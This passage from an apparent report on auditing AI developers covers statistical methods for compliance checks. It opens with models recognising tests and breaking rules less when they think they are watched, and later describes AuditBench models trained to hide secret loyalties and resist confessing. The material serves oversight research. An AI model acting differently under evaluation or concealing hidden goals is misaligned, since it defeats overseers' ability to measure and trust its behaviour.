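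However, the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less likely. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The models were from 2025, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones. Counting written mentions could also miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing so.

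A simple calculation shows how such awareness biases a test. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 2% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of an auditor's test tasks, the auditor will measure a rate of

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%,

about half the true rate. Running more of the same tests would measure the wrong number more precisely. If the next model recognised 90% of the tasks and otherwise behaved the same, the measured rate would drop to 2.8%, and an analyst might mistake this for an improvement in safety.

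This bias is a property of the system, so an analyst should be cautious about drawing conclusions from it about the developer. A company acting in good faith can still train a model that behaves better in tests, perhaps because its training tasks resembled them. If compliant developers and violators are equally likely to produce such a model, the behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the developer's compliance. Evidence of what the company knew would be more informative. A developer that measured the gap and left it out of its system card might have made a misleading statement, and training the model on the auditor's own test tasks would be grounds for suspicion.

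### The inspection game

Game theorists use the term "inspection game" for a contest in which an inspector decides when to check, the other side decides when to break the rules, and each tries to anticipate the other.

Suppose that violating a rule for one month is worth $1 million to a developer, and that an adverse finding would cost it $10 million in fines and lost business. An audit detects 80% of violations in progress. If α is the chance of an audit that month, violating does not pay when

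α × 0.8 × $10 million ≥ $1 million,

which requires α to be at least 12.5%, or one audit every eight months on average. If the auditor announces an audit for every eighth month, the developer will comply in that month and violate in the other seven. If the auditor instead gives every month a 12.5% chance and keeps the draw secret, the developer has nothing to gain from violating in any month. The average number of audits is the same.

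In this example, a violation leaves no trace once it ends. A predictable annual audit can still work well for duties that leave dated records, such as publishing a report or running a test before a release, because the auditor can check the whole year's records at once.

The example also depends on the $10 million figure. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even if an audit were certain to happen, with a sensitivity of 0.8 the expected fine would be at most $800,000, less than the developer's gain. Any further deterrence would have to come from customers, investors or other laws.

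The violation rate also depends on the auditor's incentives. If an audit costs $400,000 and has an 80% chance of detecting a violation, and the auditor values catching one at $5 million, an audit is worthwhile only when the probability of violation is above 10%, since 0.1 × 0.8 × $5 million is $400,000. When violations are rarer than that, the auditor has no reason to audit, and developers who notice this have more reason to violate. In the simplest version of the game, the violation rate settles at 10%. Doubling a developer's cost from a finding to $20 million would halve the audit rate needed for deterrence but leave the violation rate at 10%, because the auditor would audit less. A law that fixes the number of audits prevents this response.

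Base rates, transition probabilities and error rates therefore all depend on the audit policy in force when the data were collected. Using an error rate from an earlier policy can badly distort an estimate. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors under the new system reported that about 33% of readings exceeded the limit. Correcting this figure with the old sensitivity of 35% would have given an estimate of 95%, whereas the back-checks indicated about 38%.

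Regulators could make the same mistake with Illinois. Developers commission voluntary audits and can prepare for them at leisure, so error rates from those audits may be quite wrong for the compulsory ones that start in 2028. A change in who assigns the auditors, which California's officials have suggested, would require new estimates.

### Random timing and hidden tests

An auditor can make preparation less useful by arriving unannounced on random dates. Random selection also makes the timing ignorable by design, because the dates don't depend on compliance. In Gujarat, everyone knew that auditors faced a 20% chance of a back-check, but the visits came without notice.

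Even when an annual audit has a fixed date, the auditor can choose at random which of the past year's training runs or releases to examine. Suppose a developer broke the rules in 20% of its training runs, and the auditor detects the breach in 80% of the rule-breaking runs it examines. A random sample of ten runs would reveal at least one breach 83% of the time. The developer would have to keep a complete list of its runs, or the worst ones might be missing from the list the auditor samples.

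More frequent checks can also help. Around sites that measured pollution every third day instead of every sixth, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Zou cautions that even this schedule may be open to gaming, since a response appeared at sites far from any daily monitor.

Surprise visits do not help if the model recognises the test. The auditor then needs test tasks that look like ordinary use, or a random sample of what the model did for real customers, much as the researchers measured the emissions of Volkswagen's cars on the road. Using customer data raises privacy problems, so the auditor may have to work on the developer's premises or with redacted records.

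### Independent assignment and payment

The Gujarat results support having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor. But a company can still influence an auditor it did not choose. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studied a Chinese reform that assigned private firms to run air quality stations in cities. The assignments were unrelated to the cities' economic or environmental characteristics, and the firms did not operate stations in their home cities.

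*Strategic Capture of Monitors* reports that, after the reform, the monitoring firms became 16.6 percentage points more likely to win other contracts from the local governments whose air they monitored, compared with a base rate of 12.5%. After a firm won such a contract, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, but satellite measurements did not change. The increase in contracts appeared where officials were young enough to be promoted, with no effect among those aged 58 or older.

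An independent auditor of AI developers should therefore not sell them other services, or expect to do so soon. OpenAI has given METR free computing credits, which raises a similar concern. A regulator could also have a second team repeat a random sample of each auditor's checks, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

### Making silence informative

Requiring reports on fixed dates makes withholding easier to notice. In the earlier example, one review in five went missing for ordinary reasons, which gave the developer a plausible excuse. Suppose a legal duty reduces ordinary losses to 2%, but the developer still withholds three quarters of the alarming reviews. The probability of a missing review is then 31.4% if the developer is in violation and 9.4% if it is complying, a ratio of 3.4. A missing review in month 12 would raise the probability of violation from 19.9% to 45.5%, almost as much as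 an alarm would.

This works only for reports that a developer must file whether or not anything has happened. SB 53 requires regular summaries of internal risk, so the state can see when one is late. The law's incident reports are due only after an incident, so a month without one could mean that nothing happened or that the developer failed to report it. A monthly statement that no reportable incident had occurred would close this gap, and a false statement would be a separate breach.

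Penalties also affect whether developers withhold evidence. In Mu and colleagues' model of selective reporting, an agency chooses which days to report by weighing the penalty for violations, the penalty for missing data and the cost of measuring. It reports every day only if the penalty for leaving one out is at least the cost of measuring that day plus the penalty for one more violation. Under SB 53, hiding an incident adds at most another $1 million in fines if the state finds out, and nothing if it does not. A developer might well take that risk when the incident would reveal a much more expensive failure.

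Compulsory reports can also be false. The auditors in Gujarat filed their reports but apparently made up some of the readings, so a regulator needs to check a sample against the original records.

### Modelling the reporting process

When reports are still missing, the analyst can assign a missing report a probability in each state, as in the examples above, but these probabilities are usually unknown. Atarmla notes that the observed data alone cannot identify why reports are missing, and leaves a penalty for silence to future work.

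An analyst who doesn't know how often the developer withholds alarming reviews can report a range. If one review in five goes missing for ordinary reasons, and the developer withholds anywhere from none to all of the remaining alarming ones, the probability of violation given a missing review in month 12 is between 19.9% and 31.6%.

Independent data can sometimes replace missing evidence. Mu and colleagues used readings from monitors within 20 miles to estimate missing pollution readings. The nearby readings explained 81% of the variation in recorded values, but could be used to estimate only 39% of the missing ones. AI developers have no equivalent of nearby monitors, but comparing a deployed model's answers over time could reveal a change that its developer did not report.

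A regulator with legal access can measure withholding directly by demanding a random sample of the missing reviews. In the original example, with 23.1% of developers in violation, about 18 of every 40 missing reviews would contain an alarm, compared with about seven if reviews were missing for reasons unrelated to their contents. A few dozen reviews could therefore show whether developers were withholding bad news, if the developers had written the reviews and kept them.

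## How can the estimate be tested, and what can be said with weaker assumptions?

A latent-state model can fit every proxy in the record and still be wrong about compliance. Suppose complaints, critical articles and watchdog ratings all rise when a developer is in the news. A two-state model will fit these proxies well, but its states will represent whether the developer is in the news rather than whether it complies. To detect this error, the analyst has to compare the model with evidence that was not used to fit it.

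### Why a good fit proves little

With only three proxies, even a model that wrongly assumes independence can fit perfectly. A fourth proxy gives 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so the model can fail to fit.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* measured how often standard checks detect a wrong model. The study simulated 504,000 datasets, each with 500 to 5,000 patients and four tests. The first two tests shared errors among patients with the disease, but the fitted model assumed that errors on all four were independent. Depending on the statistic, the checks detected a poor fit in 64.5% to 74.3% of cases. They identified the right pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time, and pointed to the third and fourth tests, which had no shared errors, 50% to 65% of the time. An analyst who relied on the checks to decide where to add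 a dependence term would therefore have corrected the wrong pair more often than the right one. The model also overestimated the sensitivity of the first two tests by a median of nine percentage points. With a handful of developers instead of hundreds of patients, the checks would detect a poor fit even less often.

### Forecasting the next audit

A more demanding test is to forecast an audit's result and record the forecast before the auditors start. The forecast should be about what the auditors will find, since nobody observes the violation itself. In the running example, the probability of a violation just before the audit in month 13 was 46.3%. An audit with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 would then find a violation with a probability of

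0.8 × 0.463 + 0.05 × 0.537 = 39.7%.

Two common scores measure how good such a forecast was. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the audit finds a violation and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. For the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, higher is better. A useful comparison is a forecaster who ignores all the evidence about the developer and always gives the long-run share of audits that find a violation, 22.3%:

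| Forecast | Brier score if the audit finds a violation | Brier score if it finds nothing | Log score if it finds a violation | Log score if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 39.7% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| Long-run share, 22.3% | 0.60 | 0.05 | −1.50 | −0.25 |

The audit in the example did find a violation, so the model had the better score. It would have had the worse score if the audit had been clean, so a single result is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an audit finds a violation after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is −4.6. A forecast of 0.1% would barely change the Brier score but would lower the log score to −6.9.

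It takes many audits to show that a model forecasts better than always using the long-run share of audits with findings. Suppose that share is 25%, and a model correctly forecasts a 10% chance of a finding for half of all audits and a 40% chance for the rest. The model's average Brier score would be 0.165, compared with 0.1875 for always forecasting 25%. The gap between the two scores varies so much from audit to audit that its expected average would reach twice its standard error only after about 117 audits. Six companies with one audit a year each would take almost 20 years to reach that number.

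A model can forecast audit findings accurately and still be wrong about the true violation rate, because common violations that auditors often miss can produce as many findings as rarer ones that they usually detect.

### How many audits calibration needs

A model is calibrated if the events it gives a 20% probability happen 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Analysts can check this across developers by grouping similar forecasts and counting the findings in each group.

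Small samples can make even a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) reports 100 simulated studies of a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. The simulation made the model's predicted risks exactly right, and each study had 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the studies' estimates of the actual risk ranged from 0 to about 30%. For those with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimates ranged from about 60% to 100%.

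A common rule of thumb for testing forecasts is to have at least 100 cases in which the event happened and 100 in which it didn't, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) reached similar figures by resampling a large dataset. Riley and colleagues regard such rules as only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how widely the forecasts vary. If 22.3% of audits find a violation, it would take about 450 audits to get 100 that do, or 75 years of annual audits at six companies.

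A cruder check needs fewer audits: compare the total number of findings with the total forecast. Suppose the model gives each of 30 audits a 20% chance of finding a violation. If the model is right and the results are independent, there will be between 2 and 11 findings about 98% of the time, so a total outside that range would be strong evidence against the model. But if the true chance were 10%, the total would fall outside the range only 18% of the time. Five years of annual audits at six companies could therefore expose a very bad model, but would usually miss one that forecast twice the true rate.

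### Withholding a source of evidence

Proxies arrive more often than audits, so an analyst can also fit the model without one proxy and then use the model to predict it. Suppose the remaining evidence puts the average probability of violation at 60% in one group of months and 10% in another. If the withheld proxy has the usual error rates, it should raise alarms in 28% of the first group and 13% of the second. With about 110 months in each group, the analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, if the months were independent. Data from six developers over about three years could provide enough months.

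If the withheld proxy raises alarms equally often in both groups, either it is uninformative or the hidden state is not compliance. A successful prediction is weaker evidence when the withheld proxy has the same origin as the others, because proxies that all reflect publicity would predict each other well even if none of them tracked compliance. The analyst should therefore withhold the proxy that works most differently from the rest, such as an outside test of the model's safeguards.

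### Planting violations and repeating audits

Auditors' sensitivity is easiest to measure when someone else already knows which files contain violations. With the developer's consent, a regulator could remove a required approval from a copy of a release file, or backdate a test report, and see whether the auditors notice. The regulator could also include unaltered files to measure how often the auditors make false findings. The auditors must not know which files were altered. If they find 16 of 20 planted violations, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 94%.

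The result applies only to violations like the planted ones. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that the models would not confess to when asked directly. An automated investigator then tried to uncover the behaviours, and its success varied greatly with how the researchers had implanted them. Models that had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training not to confess made the behaviours harder to uncover. These were audits of models, but auditors of a company's records could face the same problem. For example, a missing signature is much easier to plant than a test that staff designed to be passed, and it is probably easier to find.

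An audit's sensitivity also depends on how severe the breach is. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats a capability test's detection rate as a function of the level of danger being tested for. A regulator could do the same for audits by planting both minor and serious breaches and reporting a separate sensitivity for each.

Repeat audits measure how well auditors detect real violations. In the Gujarat experiment, the auditors and the engineers who checked their work used the same technology and standardised procedures, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs. Their readings therefore could not have disagreed because of different instruments. A second team of AI auditors would need the same access as the first. Both teams may miss the same violations, so the regulator should also plant some violations itself.

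### Simulating a world that breaks the assumptions

In a simulation, the analyst knows which developers are in violation and can choose which assumption to break. Suppose the analyst simulates 10,000 developers using the earlier example, in which three proxies copy one news story. All three proxies will raise alarms for about 1,597 developers. A model that treats the proxies as independent will predict about 1,500 violators among those developers, but only about 800 will be in violation.

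More realistic simulations could follow the approach of Okkaoglu and colleagues in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. They generated data from three models of dependence, then fitted models that made other assumptions. An analyst of AI developers could simulate entrenched violations, withheld reviews and auditors who grow lenient, then fit the basic model and measure its error. The analyst should also count how often the model's 95% intervals contain the true value. In the diagnostic study, the intervals often missed it when the fitted model wrongly assumed independence. Allowing for dependence between test results in patients with the disease reduced precision only slightly, so Okkaoglu and colleagues recommend doing so even when researchers are unsure that the dependence exists.

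### Correcting an average with a random sample

A regulator who only wants to know how common breaches are can do without a hidden state. The method in Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues' *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses a small random sample of true answers to correct the average of a cheap but unreliable prediction. With *N* unaudited cases and *n* audited ones, the estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x̃*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ].

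Here *f* is the proxy's verdict and *y* the audit's result, and both are 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. The first term is the proxy's average over the unaudited cases, and the second is its average error in the audited ones. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(*v*₁/*n* + *v*₂/*N*),

where *v*₁ is the variance of the proxy's errors and *v*₂ the variance of its verdicts.

There are too few developers to use this method on companies, but it could work on training runs. Suppose a rule requires staff to monitor every run, and an automated checker reads the logs of 5,200 runs. Auditors examine 200 of these runs, chosen at random, and find that 28 broke the rule. The checker had flagged 26 of those 28 and eight compliant runs, so it overstated the breach rate in the sample by three percentage points (17% instead of 14%). It flagged 15% of the other 5,000 runs, and subtracting the three points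 gives a corrected estimate of 12%.

| Method | Estimated breach rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone, ignoring its errors | 15% | 14.0% to 16.0% |
| Audits alone | 14% | 9.2% to 18.8% |
| Checker corrected by audits | 12% | 8.8% to 15.2% |

Without the checker, auditors would have needed about 440 audits to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one. The interval from the checker alone is much narrower, but only because it doesn't account for the checker's mistakes.

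Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real data where they knew the answer. They needed 35 field-checked plots to show that the Amazon had lost forest, but only 21 when they also used predictions from satellite images. In a study of proteins, the number of checked examples they needed fell from 799 to 316, and in one of gene expression it fell only from 900 to 764. In every application, treating the predictions as true produced an interval that missed the right answer.

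*PPI++* (2023) points out that poor predictions can make the original method worse than using the audits alone. If the checker had flagged 15% of runs at random, the margin of error would have been 7.0 percentage points instead of 4.8. *PPI++* solves this by giving the predictions less weight when they are inaccurate.

The method needs no assumptions about the proxy's error rates or about independence between proxies. In its basic form, though, it requires auditors to choose cases at random from the same population, so audits prompted by suspicion would bias the correction. It also gives no estimate for a single unaudited firm. The three-point correction shows that the checker flags too many runs on average but not which flags are wrong, so it can't establish whether a particular firm complied.

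### Reporting a range

Prediction-powered inference assumes that audit results are correct. If auditors miss some violations, the corrected estimate will be too low. Partial identification allows for such errors by reporting every violation rate consistent with the data and with stated limits on the audit's errors.

Suppose auditors find violations at 10% of developers and never make false findings. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, uses the relation

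true rate = share of audits with a finding / sensitivity.

If the sensitivity is between 0.5 and 0.9, the true rate is between 0.10/0.9 and 0.10/0.5, or 11% and 20%. The analyst does not have to say which value in this range is most likely. If the specificity could be as low as 0.95, the lower limit falls to 6%, because some of the findings may be false.

If we again assume that there are no false findings, the same information implies that between 1.2% and 11.1% of developers with a clean audit are in violation. This range describes those developers as a group, so it doesn't account for anything else known about a particular one.

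The range widens if some developers escape auditing, and the reason they escape matters. Suppose auditors examined only 60% of developers:

| What the analyst assumes about unaudited developers | Range for the violation rate among all developers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7% to 52% |
| No more likely to be in violation than audited ones | 6.7% to 20% |
| No less likely to be in violation than audited ones | 11% to 52% |

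The second row suits a regulator that audits the developers it suspects, and the third row suits voluntary audits, which developers with something to hide may avoid.

Stoye developed these ranges for the early covid-19 pandemic, when few people had taken a test. He assumed only that infected people were at least as likely to be tested as uninfected people, and that the test's sensitivity was between 0.7 and 0.95. By mid-April 2020, he could show that the infection was much deadlier than flu in Italy.

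An assumption that sounds cautious can still be too strong. Stoye criticises an earlier proposal by Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, who assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. This implies that at least 10% of people with a negative result are infected, so the infection rate among those tested could not be zero even in a town with no positive tests. To avoid the same problem, an analyst of AI developers should put limits on the audit's sensitivity, which planted violations can measure, rather than on the share of clean audits that are correct. If sensitivity is instead measured using repeat audits that are themselves imperfect, the result will also be a range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows how to calculate the resulting limits on the violation rate.

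All these ranges assume the 10% is exact. If it came from ten findings in 100 audits, its 95% confidence interval would be 4.9% to 17.6%, and the range for the violation rate would widen from 11%–20% to 5%–35%.

### Looking repeatedly without adding false alarms

A regulator who repeats an ordinary statistical test after every new result will eventually get a false alarm. Sequential tests limit the chance of ever getting one, however often the regulator tests.

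One such test works like a series of fair bets. Suppose a regulator spot-checks random training runs and wants an alarm if the breach rate is above 5%. The score starts at 1. Each breach multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each clean check by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. These are the likelihood ratios for a breach rate of 20% against one of 5%. When the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1,

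so the score has no tendency to grow, and at lower rates it tends to shrink. By a result called Ville's inequality, its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The regulator can check the score daily, stop at any time, or continue for years without exceeding that 5% limit.

Three breaches in the first nine checks would raise the score to 22.8 and trigger the alarm. If the true breach rate were 20%, the alarm would take about 25 checks on average. If the rate were only slightly above 5%, this test might never raise an alarm.

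Similar tests can monitor the compliance model itself, using a score that grows when audit results contradict the model's forecasts. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) cites several such tests and proposes one for models of loan risk. Its test takes the number of bad loans each month as given and checks whether the model assigned those loans suitably higher risks than the others. For AI developers, this would distinguish a model that misjudges the overall violation rate from one that misjudges which companies are more likely to commit violations.

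The guarantee fails if one check affects the next in a way the test does not allow for. For example, three consecutive checks that found the same continuing violation would multiply the score by 64, even though there was only one violation. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies a related failure in forecasting systems that adapt during use. Many monitors assume that the order of their readings carries no information, but errors in neighbouring forecasts can be related, and adaptation can strengthen the relation. An auditor could reduce the risk of this failure by counting each violation once and drawing the runs at random from the whole record.

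### Monitoring a deployed model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a sequential test with prediction-powered inference. At each step, the monitor checks a few of the model's outputs against true answers and many more against another model's predictions. It uses both to estimate the average error rate since deployment, and raises an alarm when

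*L*ₜ > *U*₀ + ε,

where *L*ₜ is a lower limit on that average, *U*₀ is an upper limit on the error rate before deployment, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. The lower limit holds at every step simultaneously, so repeated looking does not add false alarms.

In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that the researchers made harder from step 200. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true answers. The alarm came sooner with better predictions, after an average of 509 steps when a small model supplied them and 450 when GPT-4.1 did. In a separate test on images, a monitor with no true answers never raised an alarm. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that even if such a monitor detects a change, it can't measure how harmful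 the change is.

The delay of about 220 steps is long if an expert must judge an answer at each step. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, and a regulator who insisted on 5% would have to wait longer. Because the test uses the average since deployment, a long good record can hide a brief but serious failure. Banerjee and Raju also point out that an alarm would not show why the model got worse, and they present CENTRY, which tries to estimate the source of the risk.

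### When to report the audit itself

Reporting what auditors found is often more useful than reporting a probability. An auditor who discovers that a required safety test never took place can show the empty file as evidence. The model in the running example would give only an 82.8% probability of violation after that finding, because it treats every adverse finding as equally reliable.

Reporting the findings plainly is also fairer to a developer accused of a violation. A modelled probability depends partly on the base rate, so a developer could look guilty because its competitors had broken the rules. Such a probability may be acceptable for deciding whom to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for a fine.

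The analyst should also avoid publishing a single probability when different reasonable assumptions would lead to different decisions. If three alarms give a probability between 49.8% and 94.1% depending on whether they share a source, and a regulator acts at 75%, a single number mostly reflects which assumption the analyst chose. It is better to list the alarms and say which ones are known to share a source. A single probability is more useful once auditors have measured their error rates and the model's forecasts of audit results have been more accurate than forecasts based on the long-run share.

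Readers of a plain statement still need to know how strongly a clean result suggests compliance. For example, a regulator might write: "In March 2028, auditors checked six developers' records of safety testing. They found one violation. They did not check incident reporting. In a trial, the same auditors found 16 of 20 planted violations."

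## When and whom should an auditor check next?

An auditor can use the probability of violation to decide whether a check is worth its cost. In the running example, let an audit cost 1 unit, and let each violation that it finds and ends save 10. The audit detects 80% of violations, so at a probability *p* its expected saving is 0.8 × 10 × *p*. This exceeds the cost when

*p* > 1 / (0.8 × 10) = 12.5%.

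If no new evidence arrives after the clean audit in month 0, the probability of non-compliance is 11.8% in month 3 and 13.3% in month 4, so a new audit is worthwhile from month 4. An alarm from the proxy would justify an earlier audit if the estimate were already above about 3.5%, because an alarm multiplies the odds by four and would raise the probability above the threshold.

False findings raise the probability of noncompliance above which an audit is worthwhile. If each false finding costs a compliant developer 4 units in legal and staff time, that threshold is 14.6%, which the probability passes in the sixth month.

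The rule would also let a developer avoid further audits by learning how not to trigger the proxy. If the proxy gives no warning in any month, the probability settles near 5% and never reaches the threshold, so the auditor would never return.

### What the short-sighted rule leaves out

The saving of 10 is too high because a developer that returns to compliance may break the rule again. An average violation lasts ten months and, at 1 unit of harm per month, does 10 units of harm. But in the model, ending a violation prevents only 1/(0.03 + 0.10), or 7.7, months of violation on average. Using a saving of 7.7 moves the threshold to 16.3% and the audit to the seventh month.

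An audit that pays for itself may still come too early, because the same audit would be more likely to find a violation later. This table compares fixed schedules over many years, assuming that a finding ends the violation at once and that the auditor has no proxy:

| Months between audits | Months in violation per year | Audits per year | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 3 | 3.71 |
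| 8 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.74 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1 | 2.57 |
| 16 | 1.80 | 0.75 | 2.55 |
| 24 | 2.08 | 0.5 | 2.58 |
| Never | 2.77 | 0 | 2.77 |

Auditing every four months costs more than never auditing. The best interval is 16 months, though an annual audit is almost as good.

These figures leave out deterrence, which could easily matter more than detection. In the table, annual audits lower the total cost by only 0.20 a year compared with no audits. If the prospect of an annual audit also halved the monthly chance of entering violation, to 1.5%, the total cost would fall by another 0.74, to 1.83.

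The auditor also learns from audits about error rates and how quickly compliance changes, which improves later decisions about every developer. The short-sighted rule does not account for this benefit.

The threshold also doesn't determine whom to audit when several developers pass it and there are staff for only one audit. The auditor should then compare expected savings rather than probabilities. A developer with a 30% chance of a violation worth 5 offers an expected saving of 1.2, while one with a 15% chance of a violation worth 20 offers 2.4 and should come first.

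### Planning ahead

A partially observable Markov decision process is a hidden Markov model with decisions added. Each month the planner chooses an action, such as auditing or waiting, which has a cost and can change both the hidden state and the evidence that arrives. The planner never sees the state, so it bases each decision on the current probability of violation. The lowest achievable long-run cost from probability *p* satisfies

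*C*(*p*) = min over *u* of { *g*(*p*, *u*) + γ Σ P(*y* | *p*, *u*) × *C*(*p*ᵧ) }.

Here *u* is the action, *g* is this month's expected harm plus the cost of any audit, and *y* is the evidence that may follow. *p*ᵧ is the new probability after that evidence, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future costs. A computer can start with a guess for *C*, calculate the right-hand side for many values of *p*, and use the result as the next guess, repeating until the guess stops changing.

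Finding the best audit schedule is easy for one developer with one obligation. With six developers who share the same auditors, the planner has to track a probability of compliance for each. Dividing each probability into 20 levels gives 64 million combinations, and adding obligations soon makes an exact solution impossible to compute. In practice, an auditor would rank the possible checks by their approximate value and revise the ranking as evidence arrives.

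Part of that value is the value of information, which is how much seeing the audit result first improves a decision on average. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to suspend a model's release. Suspending it causes a loss of 2, and allowing it despite a violation causes a loss of 10, so without an audit the regulator should suspend when the probability of violation is above 20%. At exactly 20%, either choice has an expected loss of 2. An audit with the usual error rates would reduce the expected loss to 0.8, so the value of its information is 1.2.

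At 50%, the result is worth only 0.15. Above about 54%, it is worth nothing, because even a clean result would leave the probability above 20% and the regulator would suspend anyway. If the purpose of an audit is to inform a decision, the developer under the most suspicion may not be the best one to check. Auditing that developer may still be worthwhile to end the violation or gather proof.

### Finding violations or measuring them

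An auditor who checks only suspects finds more violations but learns little about everyone else. Imagine 1,000 training runs, of which a model rates 100 as risky. Thirty of the risky runs broke a rule, as did 45 of the other 900. An auditor who can check 60 runs, and who never makes a mistake, would expect these results:

| Where the 60 checks go | Violations found | What the auditor learns about all 1,000 runs |
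|---|---|---|
| All on risky runs | 18 | Nothing about the 45 violations elsewhere |
| 45 on risky runs, 15 on others | 14 | Breach rate, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points |
| At random | 4 or 5 | Breach rate, with a standard error of about 3 points |

Errors in the first approach can also go uncorrected. If the risk model leaves out a kind of violation, the auditor never checks the runs that would reveal the mistake.

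The IRS uses random audits to measure evasion and separate, targeted audits to collect tax. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether a single set of audits could do both. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers, then tested different methods of choosing 600 returns a year to audit. Each method received audit results a year late, as it would in practice.

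Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first predicts how much tax each return understates. It then groups returns with similar risk scores, draws groups with a probability proportional to their average score, and picks returns at random within each group. Risky returns are therefore more likely to face an audit, but every return's chance is known. To estimate the average understatement, the method divides each audited amount by that return's chance of selection:

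estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*/*pᵢ*,

where *N* is the number of returns in the population, *yᵢ* is the amount found on an audited return and *pᵢ* is its chance of selection. Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson estimation. An audited return with a 1% chance of selection stands for 100 returns, so the estimate is correct on average even though the sample is full of suspects.

| Method | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
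|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, most tax | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less variable | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

All four targeted methods found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and the differences among them were within the margin of error. More than half of the random audits found almost nothing, so targeting also spared compliant taxpayers from audits.

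Adaptive Bin Sampling had almost no bias, but a single estimate from it could easily be wrong by 30%. The typical error, including both bias and random variation, was about 19% for the method that audited only the returns with the highest predictions and about 10% for the method that chose a tenth of its audits at random. Both of these methods used the prediction model to estimate results for the returns that nobody audited. Henderson and colleagues still consider them unacceptable for many public purposes, because nothing guarantees that their bias will stay small. More audits reduce random variation but may not reduce bias.

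An auditor of AI developers could use the same method on training runs, releases or incident files, but would have to record each item's chance of being selected before drawing the sample.

### Does escalating scrutiny work?

Many regulators respond to a violation by watching the offender more closely. Under the US Clean Air Act, high-priority violators faced more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs, and they left this status only after resolving every outstanding violation.

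In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2018), Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated what this system achieved, using 2.3 million quarterly observations of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. In their model, each plant decides every quarter whether to invest in pollution control, weighing the cost against the inspections and fines it expects. They inferred costs from the plants' past decisions, then simulated other ways of setting fines.

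In the first simulation, all violators faced the same fines and high priority status had no cost of its own. When average fines stayed the same, pollution damage rose 164%, from $1.5 million to $4.0 million per plant each quarter. Keeping damage at its original level required average fines to rise 519%, from $320 to $1,980. Escalation works in this model because a plant with a first violation can avoid the heavy fines by fixing the problem, so the regulator seldom has to impose them. Doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced damage by only 3.3%.

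These simulations changed the fines but kept the regulator's rule for choosing inspections, so they do not show how much the extra inspections contributed. They also assume that plants correctly anticipate how the regulator will behave. SB 53 caps AI developers' fines at $1 million per violation, which leaves little room to escalate them. Auditing more often after a proven violation might be easier to arrange, but this study is only indirect evidence that it would work.

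Texas's environmental regulator extends the idea from a single plant to its owner. It gives each plant a score based on five years of violations, and each firm an average of its plants' scores. A bad record at one plant therefore makes inspections more likely at the others. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, studied 7,379 plants from 2012 to 2020. An average plant had a 28% chance of inspection in a year if it and its owner had clean records, and a 44% chance if both records were among the worst. Violations at plants with the same owner had a correlation of about 0.5.

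The researchers then simulated a larger budget that raised the average chance of inspection by ten percentage points. For firms with several plants, they compared the social cost of violations with what it would have been if the regulator had ignored scores when assigning the extra inspections:

| How the regulator assigns the extra inspections | Change in social cost | Part due to better targeting | Part due to deterrence |
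|---|---|---|---|
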